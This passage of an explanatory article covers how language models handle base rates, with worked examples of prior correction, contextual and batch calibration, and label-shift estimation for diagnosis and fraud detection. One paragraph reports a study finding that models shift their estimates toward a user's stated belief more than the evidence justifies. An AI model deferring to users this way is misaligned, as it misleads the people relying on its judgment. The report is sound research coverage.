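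With retrieval, software looks up a statistic for the place or patient, so nobody has to enter it by hand. Fukushima and colleagues recommend building databases of disease rates for individual regions and hospitals for this purpose, though they did not test one. Even with the statistic in its prompt, the model can misjudge how much weight to give it. The software may also find nothing useful, and web access did not correct GPT-4.1's failures on the population questions.

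Retrieved text can displace a correct answer. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a language model received a conventional classifier's diagnosis along with retrieved medical text. The classifier was right in 88 of 96 cases, but the language model's output mentioned the true diagnosis in only 69, so it left out a correct diagnosis from the classifier in at least 19 cases. The model was given medical text rather than local disease rates, but a model could misuse such rates in the same way.

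Software can avoid the weighting problem by doing the multiplication itself. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the symptoms from a patient's notes, and a set of rules scores how well each disease fits them. The program then looks up each disease's prevalence for the patient's age, sex and region, multiplies it by the score, and scales the results so they add up to one.

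This resembles Bayes' rule, but the scores are not likelihoods. They cannot exceed 1, and a rule counts only if its score is above 0.4, so the best-fitting disease can score at most 2.5 times as high as any other candidate. A real test result can be hundreds of times as probable under one disease as under another. If a rival on the list is 100 times as common, the rare disease's probability cannot exceed 2.4%, even though Fan and colleagues say that a strong fit can outweigh a low prevalence and keep rare but dangerous conditions under consideration.

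The system's first diagnosis was correct for 44.8% of a set of artificial patients, compared with 39.8% without the probabilistic step and 39.0% for GPT-4o alone. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the local prevalence figures.

### Wrong figures and double counting

A model that calculates correctly will still get the wrong answer if it is given the wrong base rate. Suppose a bank tells a model that 1% of its payments are fraudulent when the true rate is 0.1%. For a payment with a warning sign whose likelihood ratio is 18, the model would then calculate a 15.4% probability of fraud instead of 1.8%. With the earlier costs of $5 for a false alarm and $200 for a missed fraud, the bank would block the payment when it should let it through. The bank could easily get such a figure by counting alerts instead of confirmed frauds, or by using data from a period when fraud was more common.

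A model may not object when a user gives it an implausible base rate. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates when the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's own. It found that models shifted towards the user's belief by more than a rational response to the information would explain. The tasks involved conversations and moral or cultural judgments, not base rates, but models may defer to users about base rates too. Some resistance would be reasonable, since a model's general knowledge gives it grounds to doubt a claim that 40% of card payments are fraudulent.

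A correct base rate can also mislead if it already accounts for some of the evidence, because the model may count that evidence twice. Suppose that 0.5% of all patients with a fever in a city have malaria, but 20% of those who have recently visited a malaria region do. Recent travel therefore multiplies the odds by about 50. At a travel clinic where every patient has made such a trip, the base rate is 20%, and the trip adds no information. A model that starts from 20% and then multiplies the odds by 50 because the notes mention travel will arrive at 93%.

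Retrieved cases can cause the opposite error. When software picks similar past payments from records with the normal fraud rate, as in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the share of frauds among them already reflects how rare fraud is. Adding "only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent" to the prompt may then lead the model to lower a reasonable estimate. The tables in *MoBayes* avoid this problem because they leave out prevalence, so a hospital could multiply in its local rates once.

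Double counting can also happen after the model has answered. If a bank measures a model's prior with a prompt that omits the fraud rate, then adds the rate to the prompt and still applies the correction formula, it adjusts for the same rate twice. It should either leave the rate out of the prompt or measure the model's prior again with the rate included.

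## Removing a model's preference for certain answers

Even when a prompt includes the right base rate, a model may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the case, such as how common its wording is in ordinary text. The usual remedy is to measure the probability the model gives each answer when the input contains no evidence, then divide its later probabilities by these values. This amounts to prior correction that treats all classes as equally common, so it can make the model's answers worse where one class really is more common.

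### Three preferences in GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do a new task after reading a few solved examples in its prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the results depended heavily on incidental choices. In one test, a small version of GPT-3 read four labelled film reviews and then classified others as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples could raise its accuracy from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93%.

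The researchers identified three preferences behind this instability. Majority-label bias is a preference for the answer that appears most often among the examples. In a test of factual recall, 50% of the small model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 25% should have. Recency bias is a preference for the answers nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

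Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose answers that are frequent in its pretraining text. When GPT-3 sorted entries into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics more often when their names were more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). Because this bias depends on the label's wording, a model can have it even if it estimates well how many entries are about books.

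Together, the three preferences often shifted all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at the usual 50% threshold, but raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy. Its probabilities separated positive reviews from negative ones but were at the wrong level, as Gemma 7B's were for incomes.

### Dividing by the answer to an empty question

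Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, first measures the model's preference by replacing the item to be judged with a content-free input such as "N/A" and keeping the rest of the prompt, including its examples. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, while a model without a preference would give 50%. For each real item, the method then divides each answer's probability by that answer's probability for the content-free input and picks the answer with the largest result.

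Suppose the model scores the content-free input at 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a review at 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. Dividing the review's scores by the content-free scores gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Scaled to add up to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative.

This is the correction formula from the opening section with the new base rate set to 50% for each class. If 90% of the reviews are positive, we also need to multiply 0.39 by 0.9 and 0.61 by 0.1, then rescale, which gives a probability of 0.85 that the review is positive. Changing the prediction to negative was a mistake for this population because contextual calibration removes a preference but doesn't supply the true base rate.

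Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean something like zeroing a weighing scale, which they distinguish from the statistical sense used so far.

Without examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the 14 topics rose from 22.0% to 59.7%, a bigger gain than the 30 percentage points given as the maximum in the abstract. The model had little room to improve on film reviews, where its accuracy with four examples rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. The classes were equally common in both the topics and the film reviews, so aiming for equal classes could only help.

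The choice of content-free input also affected accuracy. With one example in the prompt, the small model's accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% after calibrating with the word "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

### Random words and whole batches

Later methods keep the division but estimate the preference differently. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed that "N/A" is not neutral. Calibrating GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with "N/A" made it lean towards "positive" on reviews. An input like "N/A" also misses preferences that depend on the subject matter. When GPT-J had to label tweets as "hate" or "neutral", it showed no preference on random English words but gave "hate" a probability of 95% on random words from the tweets. The two classes were nearly equally common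 in that set of tweets.

Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore draws random words from the unlabelled texts to make a meaningless passage of average length. It repeats this 20 times, averages the probability the model gives each answer, and divides the model's probabilities for a real text by these averages. On three sets of tweets, with eight examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-3's macro-F1 score from 47 to 62 out of 100, compared with 50 for contextual calibration. Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of cases found. It gives every class the same weight, however rare, so it suits a method that aims for equal classes better than plain accuracy does.

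Changing the labels to "X" and "Y" also removed the preference tied to the tweets, but GPT-J did best with the original labels after domain-context calibration. Meaningful labels apparently help a model identify the task, even though they also introduce a preference.

However, the preference this method removes may be partly correct. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model deciding from medical descriptions whether patients are sick or healthy. Such descriptions are more often about sick people, so ordinary medical words push the model towards "sick". If most patients in the clinic are sick, that preference is a useful estimate of the base rate, and dividing it out makes the model worse.

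*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem with empty inputs. Many tasks involve judging how two sentences are related, and when both are "N/A", the model may predict that one follows from the other because they are identical. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81% to 57%.

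Batch calibration averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled items, rather than using an artificial input, and divides each item's probabilities by that average. Around ten items are enough for good results. The table shows average accuracy over 13 tasks with one example per class in the prompt.

| Method | Preference estimated from | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
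| No correction | – | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | Empty inputs such as "N/A" | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch calibration | Real items | 74.4% | 81.1% |

### How a batch average can erase a real imbalance

The batch average is the implicit prior from the opening section, so it also reflects the evidence in the items. Suppose a model has no preference between the two labels and, on average, gives positive reviews a 0.9 probability of being positive and negative reviews 0.1. In a batch where 90% of the reviews are positive, its average probability for "positive" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Batch calibration treats this average as a preference. It divides each label's probability by that label's average and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a review's probability of being positive can drop from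 0.75 to 0.40, which changes its label to negative.

If 0.75 is right when the classes are equally common, the score should have risen to 0.96, not fallen, when 90% of reviews are positive. Multiplying by the base rate after batch calibration only partly corrects the error. The result is 0.86, because dividing by 82% removed more than the model's prior.

The effect is worse for rare classes. Suppose a fraud model correctly uses a base rate of 1% and assigns a 15.4% probability of fraud to a payment with the warning sign from the opening section. The model's average probability of fraud over all payments is 1%, and dividing by that average raises the 15.4% to 94.7%. A bank that blocks payments above 50% would then block every payment with the sign, although most are legitimate. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which would lead to the same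 decision here.

This may have happened in their tests of PaLM 2-S with no examples in the prompt. Batch calibration slightly raised the model's average accuracy over the 13 tasks, but lowered it from 86% to 68% on CB, which tests whether a text implies a statement. Accuracy also fell from 69% to 65% on MRPC and from 60% to 56% on QQP, which test whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. About two-thirds of the pairs in MRPC have the same meaning, so equal classes are the wrong target for that task.

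Zhou and colleagues don't give a cause, and CB has only 56 test items. But they also tried a version that uses labelled data to choose how strongly to correct, and its largest gains over the standard correction were on the same three tasks. Accuracy on CB rose from 75% to 84%, while the average gain across all tasks was only one point.

Labelled items also make it possible to keep class frequencies from affecting the estimate. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) average a model's probabilities within each true class, then average those averages. In the review example, this gives (0.9 + 0.1)/2, or 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference.

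Reif and Schwartz used this measure on ten models and 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the preferences of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. Content-free correction also did worse in a 2026 comparison covered in the next section. Domain-context calibration often helped, but mostly not for instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples in the prompt. Reif and Schwartz got better results with a method that estimates the preference from the model's predictions on the examples in the prompt, whose labels are already known.

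### Common answers in Llama 3

The methods described so far adjust a model's probabilities from outside. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for the prior inside an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They used three tasks, each with one correct answer: counting identical letters, decoding a shift cipher, and forming an acronym from the first letters of several words. The cipher task resembles the one on which GPT-4 did worse when the solution was improbable text.

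Llama 3 also favoured common answers. When counting, it was accurate for multiples of ten but wrong for most other lengths. In one cipher problem, it correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l one by one, then answered "infield" instead of "infidel".

The researchers tried two remedies. They added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 to 8,000 solved problems, adjusting either all its layers or a single one. The fine-tuning data contained none of the test answers.

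| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already represented the information needed for the right answer, but its prior led it to give a different one. The prompt's effect on counting and acronyms is good evidence for this, because the added sentence contains no information about the solution. The prompt barely helped with the cipher, though the "infidel" example shows that the model can decode every letter and still write the wrong word.

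Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because thousands of solved problems could have taught the model to count or decode better, even though the test answers were new and it could not have memorized them. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters, two tasks where a prior over answers should matter little. Accuracy rose much less on these tasks. After fine-tuning, the counting errors also stopped following the popularity of the numbers and instead increased with the length of the sequence. Both results suggest that fine-tuning reduced the influence of the prior, even if it also taught some skill.

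The researchers also tried to read the answer more directly from the model's internal activity by training small networks called probes, but the probes' accuracy fell to nearly zero on answers they had not seen in training. Two methods of changing this activity to weaken the prior brought no significant improvement.

Unlike in these three tasks, the evidence in diagnosis and fraud detection is rarely conclusive, so a model that ignored its prior knowledge as instructed would still need a base rate from another source.

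### Do newer models still have these preferences?

The mix of examples in a prompt can still shift a small model's answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four examples in the prompt. With one accepted example and three rejected ones, the model accepted 58% of the answers in one dataset, close to the 56.5% that human annotators accepted. With three accepted and one rejected, it accepted 86%. In the second dataset, the model's rates were 64% and 83%, compared with the annotators' 63.5%.

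Majority-label bias therefore appeared in only one direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leans towards accepting, so a set of mostly accepted examples adds to the lean, while a set of mostly rejected ones only cancels it. They tested only one mostly accepted set, which also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the result holds, changing the ratio of accepted to rejected examples is an unreliable way to convey a base rate to a model.

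The model also made many individual errors even when its acceptance rate was realistic. In the run that accepted 58%, it wrongly accepted 33 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 30. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate was close to correct.

Larger and newer models usually have smaller preferences. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Without examples, the gap was 15 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4 for GPT-5.2. Five solved examples widened it from 15 to 57 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 2 to 10 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but narrowed it slightly for DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues note that the examples' correct letters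 may have been unevenly distributed.

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap for most of them, to under 2 points for DeepSeek-V4, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 21 points in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a weaker preference when it reasoned at length before answering. These results concern the position of an answer, so they do not show whether reasoning also corrects a wrong estimate of how common a disease or fraud is.

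Preferences for "yes" or "no" persist too. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in all the open models it tested, although larger and instruction-tuned versions generally spread their answers more evenly. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect later ones when it judges many items in one conversation. Across 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts earlier in the conversation changed the probability of the next verdict by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference, unlike in GPT-3's recency bias.

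Temkit describes this as a shift towards the earlier verdicts, but the average score is negative, which by the paper's definition means a shift away from them. The direction is therefore less certain than the size. Judging each item in a new conversation avoids the problem, whichever direction the shift takes.

Correcting a preference without retraining doesn't always work on newer models, even when the classes are equally common. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B on computer logs, half of which contained a fault. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently brought the share of logs flagged as faulty closer to half.

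## Correcting probabilities when class frequencies change

The corrections in the previous section mostly aim for equal class frequencies. When some classes are more common than others, the correction formula from the opening section needs both the prior behind the model's probabilities and the base rate in the new setting. A trained classifier's prior is the class mix of its training data, but the new base rate is often unknown.

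*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate an unknown base rate from a classifier's own outputs. Its example is a classifier trained on data from a study that recruited equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so its prior for the disease is 50%. The disease will be rarer in a clinic, but nobody knows by how much.

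### Estimating the new rate without labels

Their method is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard technique for estimating something when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is which patients are ill. The method has four steps:

1. Take the old prior as a first guess at the new rate.
2. Multiply each probability in the classifier's output by the guessed new rate of that class divided by its old prior. Then scale the results for each case so that they add up to one.
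3. Average the results over all cases. The average for each class is the next guess at its rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original outputs, until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the classifier gives five patients the probabilities of disease in the second column below. The first guess equals the old prior, so step 2 leaves these probabilities unchanged and the next guess is their average, 36%.

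| Patient | Original output | Rescaled to 36% | Rescaled to 28.3% | Final, rescaled to 19.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 83.5% | 78.0% | 67.9% |
| B | 40% | 27.3% | 20.8% | 13.5% |
| C | 20% | 12.3% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| D | 20% | 12.3% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| E | 10% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Average | 36.0% | 28.3% | 24.2% | 19.0% |

In the next round, the weight for disease is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72, and the weight for health is 0.64/0.50, or 1.28. For patient A, this gives 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 for disease and 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128 for health, which scales to an 83.5% probability of disease. The new average is 28.3%. In the following round, weights of 0.565 and 1.435 lower patient A's probability to 78.0% and the average to 24.2%. After about a dozen rounds, the guess settles at 19.0%.

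The plain average of 36% is too high because every output still contains the 50% prior. At 19%, the guessed base rate equals the average of the corrected probabilities, as it should, since correct probabilities for a population average out to its base rate. A rate of 19% also makes the observed cases most probable. Five patients are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the method needs a large batch.

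Saerens and his co-authors tested the method on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the first class made up only 10% of the test cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved using the true rate. When the two classes were equally common in the test data, EM changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also derived a statistical test of whether the class mix has changed. The test detected a change in all ten runs for every changed mix and in none for the unchanged mix.

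Researchers had warned that EM might stop at a base rate that is better than nearby values but not the best overall. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proved that the quantity EM maximises is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

### An old prior for a zero-shot model

EM still needs an old prior, and a zero-shot model has no recorded one. The usual substitute is the model's implicit prior, which is the average of its outputs on unlabelled cases from the old setting. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this substitute on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev takes an input and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of text. Its vendor describes these probabilities as calibrated.

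The researchers used five public datasets with human labels. Two contain requests to digital assistants, with 150 and 64 possible intents, but each request came with only 18 to 22 options, always including the right one. The others cover the sentiment of financial news (three classes), hate speech (three) and types of question (six). To simulate a change in base rates, they drew class mixes at random around the mix in the training data and resampled the test cases to match. Before the final analysis, they specified 35 statistical tests, five of which concerned EM. They disclose that earlier checks of their software had used some test data, mainly from financial sentiment.

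On the 50 class mixes chosen in advance, EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. It had no significant effect on the other three datasets. On one of these, question types, ECE fell by 1.1 points, but the reduction was no longer significant after adjustment for 35 tests. ECE also fell on financial sentiment and hate speech in five other sets of mixes, and over 2,000 mixes the reductions averaged 1.7 and 2.0 points, respectively.

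The next table compares EM with other corrections for Jev. It shows average ECE over a separate set of 200 random mixes, so the gains from EM differ slightly from those above.

| Dataset | No correction | EM, implicit prior | EM, true old class mix | True new class mix | Labelled recalibration, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
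| Question types | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Requests, 64 intents | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Requests, 150 intents | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

For the fifth column, the researchers rescaled Jev's probabilities from its implicit prior to the true new class mix, with no estimation. On hate speech this removed about nine points of error, while EM removed less than two. They treat this method only as a reference because the new mix is normally unknown. But a bank or hospital that has counted its own cases may know the mix, and would then do better to use its count than to run EM.

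Correcting Jev's probabilities with the true class frequencies still left an ECE of 0.183 on hate speech, so much of its error there had other causes, including overconfidence. In the original test set, Jev was at least 90% confident in its answer for 45.5% of the posts, but only 67.4% of those answers were correct.

Recalibration with labels also addresses this. The version in the last column multiplies all of a model's log probabilities by one constant, which corrects over- or underconfidence, and adds another constant for each class, which corrects a bias towards some answers. These constants correspond to the slope and intercept in the section on diagnosis. The researchers fitted them on 775 labelled sentences for financial sentiment and 1,921 labelled posts for hate speech, all from the old class mix, and then ran EM on the unlabelled new cases. On these two datasets, this gave the lowest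 error for 13 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, including trained classifiers.

On average, a moderate change in base rates did less harm than Jev's existing miscalibration. Over 2,000 mixes, Jev's ECE rose by at most one point more than that of DeBERTa-v3-large, a classifier trained on each task. But if a user accepts only answers above a fixed confidence threshold, the error rate among those answers can jump when the class mix changes. In the worst of the 200 mixes for hate speech, Jev's rose by 22 points.

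### Why the true class mix made EM worse

Starting EM from the true class mix of the old setting raised the error of all five zero-shot models above the uncorrected level on financial sentiment and hate speech. For Qwen3.5-4B on financial sentiment, it raised ECE from 0.217 to 0.498, while starting from the implicit prior (the biased model's average output) lowered it to 0.185.

The reasoner with the 30% prior for fraud shows how this happens. Over payments of which 1% are fraudulent, this reasoner's probabilities average about 9%. Someone using EM to correct them could take any of three figures as the old prior:

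- With 30%, the prior the reasoner really used, EM arrives at the correct fraud rate of 1%.
- With 9%, the implicit prior, the average already equals the guess, so EM changes nothing. It will respond if the payments change later, but it leaves the existing error in place.
- With 1%, the true fraud rate, an average of 9% looks like a ninefold rise in fraud. EM therefore raises every probability, which lifts the average to 35%, and it continues until it puts the fraud rate at 100%.

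Nobody knows the class frequencies in a zero-shot model's training data, so the implicit prior is the safer choice of old prior for EM. Jev's outputs on financial sentiment averaged 41% for "neutral", although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. With 59.5% as the old prior, EM corrects for a fall in neutral sentences that didn't happen, and lowers a probability that was already too low.

This also explains why the gains were modest. EM with the implicit prior corrects for changes in class frequencies since the old sample, but not for a bias the model had from the start. When Iqbal and colleagues ran it on resampled cases with an unchanged class mix, Jev's ECE changed by only 0.1 points on financial sentiment and 0.4 on hate speech.

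On the same two datasets, content-free correction lowered the Macro-F1 of every zero-shot model by 7.6 to 27.0 points and raised Jev's ECE on financial sentiment from 0.107 to 0.472. One likely reason is that "neutral" is a sensible answer when a model is asked for the sentiment of "N/A", so it gets a high probability. Dividing by that probability then pushes ordinary neutral sentences, the largest class, into the other two classes. Jev also sometimes returns a probability of exactly zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives very large weights. Its weights for different options differed by up to six orders of magnitude. On the other three datasets, the correction changed Macro-F1 by at most 2.7 points, except for one model, which lost 9.8 points.

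### Working back from a model's mistakes

EM relies on the size of a model's probabilities, whereas black-box shift estimation uses only the model's final answers and a record of its past mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the method with the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. Months later, the model flags 5% of patients. The true share could be even higher, because the model still applies the old prior to uncertain cases.

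The method extends the Rogan–Gladen estimator from the section on fraud to any number of classes. For each answer *i*,

share of cases the model labels *i* = sum over classes *j* of P(model answers *i* | true class is *j*) × new share of *j*

Labelled cases from the old setting give the probabilities on the right, which form a table called a confusion matrix. Unlabelled cases from the new setting give the shares on the left. There are then as many equations as unknown class shares.

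In the financial sentiment data, Nimble-9B, another model in the study of Jev, labelled 57% of the sentences positive although 29% were positive, mainly because it called half of the neutral ones positive. If a new batch contained equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive sentences, a model with these error rates would label 37% negative, 13% neutral and 50% positive. Solving the three equations would correct these shares to one third each.

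A biased, badly calibrated model can still give a correct estimate of class frequencies if its pattern of answers differs between classes. If it answers the same way for two classes, the equations have no unique solution, and, as with the Rogan–Gladen formula, the estimates are unstable if it barely separates them. The approach also gives a simple way to detect a change in class frequencies, since under label shift any such change also changes the mix of answers.

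EM uses more information and usually gives better estimates when the probabilities are good. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found that EM after recalibration did better than black-box shift estimation and a refined version of it across several datasets. Zhang and colleagues point out that EM needs the right probability for every class, not only for the top answer, a stricter requirement than a low ECE. Their alternative starts from the class mix among a model's most confident answers, then updates the rates one case at a time, from most to least confident, counting only the top answer for each case. It beat EM on two image datasets, but they did not test it on language models.

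### Supplying the new rate

Other methods let the user choose the new rate. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) treats the implicit prior as the old prior, as batch calibration does, and replaces it with either equal shares or the frequencies a user expects. In tests with GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, equal shares lowered the error rate on three of four datasets with as few as ten unlabelled texts. Using expected frequencies helped further on a set of questions in which each class made up between 2% and 28% of the total.

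Those expected frequencies came from counting labels in the training data. With only 40 labels, they usually gave worse results than assuming equally frequent classes. Fitting a slope and class constants to 600 labelled texts consistently gave better results than either method.

The method also has an iterative form, which adjusts the class constants until the average corrected probabilities match the target rates. This avoids the error in the previous section's review example, where the corrected probability was 0.86 instead of 0.96. If the model's probabilities are right for equal classes, only the correct constants make the average equal 90%. In the GPT-2 tests, though, the simple and iterative forms did about equally well.

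*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) corrects labels instead of probabilities and doesn't need the model's old prior. It assigns a whole batch of items to classes at once, choosing the assignment with the highest combined probability among those that give each class its expected share. Suppose a model gives one item probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for two classes and another item 0.1 and 0.9. Taken separately, both items go to the second class. If each class should receive one item, the choice is between 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the first item moves to the first class.

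Correcting the probabilities with the true class shares raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points on 17 image datasets and 15.5 points on four text datasets. The models were CLIP, which matches images with text, and BERT, an early language model. When the researchers instead estimated the shares by black-box shift estimation from ten labelled examples per class, accuracy still rose on all four text datasets but fell on 13 of the 17 image datasets. On one dataset of scenes, accuracy dropped from 47% to 26%.

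OTTER also needs a batch of cases, so it cannot classify a payment as it arrives. A variant learns class weights from an unlabelled batch and applies them to single cases, but it improved accuracy on only 9 of the 17 image datasets.

Shin and colleagues argue that OTTER makes the same predictions as an ideal classifier when it has the true class shares and a calibrated model. This cannot be true when a class is rare and the evidence is weak. In the example of a million payments, only 1.8% of the detector's alerts were correct, so the most accurate policy is to label every payment legitimate. OTTER would have to label 1,000 payments fraudulent to match the base rate, and only about 18 of those would be fraudulent.

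### Where correction fails

EM is not guaranteed to work when a model's probabilities are inaccurate, even with the implicit prior. Iqbal and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 150 classes by distorting correct probabilities before running EM. Without correction, 36% of the assumed class mix was in the wrong classes. EM reduced this to 7% with accurate or overconfident probabilities, 8% with probabilities that favoured some classes, and 9% with underconfident ones. These results are encouraging, but a real model's errors may be less regular than the simulated ones.

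Rescaling also cannot raise a probability of zero. Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4 to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset, and its software interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. Rounding matters most for rare classes. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, a patient whose probability was 0.4% should move to about 17%, but will stay at zero if the software rounded the 0.4% down. Rescaling likewise cannot help when an earlier step leaves the correct option off the list. A simple program that chose which group of intents to offer missed the right group for 6 to 7% of the assistant requests.

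The assumption that cases within each class look the same as before is harder to check. Suppose that 1% of payments are still fraudulent, but a new shopping app makes honest payments show the warning sign 10% of the time instead of 5%. The sign now appears on 10.8% of all payments. EM allows only the fraud rate to change, so it estimates a fraud rate of 6.8% to account for the extra signs. It then assigns a 57% probability of fraud to each payment with the sign, although only 8.3% of such payments are fraudulent. Black-box shift estimation would produce the same error. The tests on Jev could not reveal this problem, because resampling a test set changes only how often each class appears. For this reason, the researchers describe their results as an optimistic case for prior correction.

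*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) comes closer to real conditions because it studies coding agents, which differ in both success rate and behaviour. It examines a program that uses the first steps of an agent's run to predict whether the run will succeed, so that evaluators can stop the run early. The program was trained on nine agents and tested on a tenth. Cao corrected its probabilities with the tenth agent's true success rate, which nobody would know in advance.

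For predictions of failure, average confidence exceeded the share of correct predictions by 0.106 before correction and 0.042 after it. For predictions of success, the gap barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.017. Three gaps for individual agents were still above 0.10 after correction. The largest, for predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed, fell only from 0.186 to 0.142.

The improvement for failures is also mostly limited to one agent. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in every test run, but the program predicted failure for 25 of them. Correcting with a success rate of 100% automatically removes that error. Without those 25 of the 357 predictions, the published counts give a gap of about 0.042 before any correction. The correction therefore did almost nothing, on average, for the other nine agents. This is possibly because failing runs look different from one agent to another, which would violate the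 assumption behind prior correction, but Cao did not test this.

### How many labels a trained model needs

Someone with enough labels to recalibrate a zero-shot model could also train a model for the task. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a trained model needed before its Macro-F1 was clearly higher than Jev's. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. They also trained an adapter (a small set of added parameters) for the language model Qwen3.5-4B.

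| Dataset | Classes | Labels needed, DeBERTa-v3-large | Labels needed, Qwen3.5-4B with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests, 64 intents | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests, 150 intents | 150 | more than 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

Trained models overtook Jev soonest where Jev was weakest. Jev's Macro-F1 was 0.51 on hate speech, but 0.98 on the requests with 150 intents, where there was little room for improvement. A fixed number of labels also gives fewer examples per class when there are more classes, and the study cannot separate this effect from the effect of Jev's score.

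The figures exclude the labelled development data that the researchers used to choose settings. When they instead set aside a fifth of each label budget for this, the ranges for DeBERTa stayed the same, but the adapter only matched Jev on the 150 intents, where it had led by 0.4 points.

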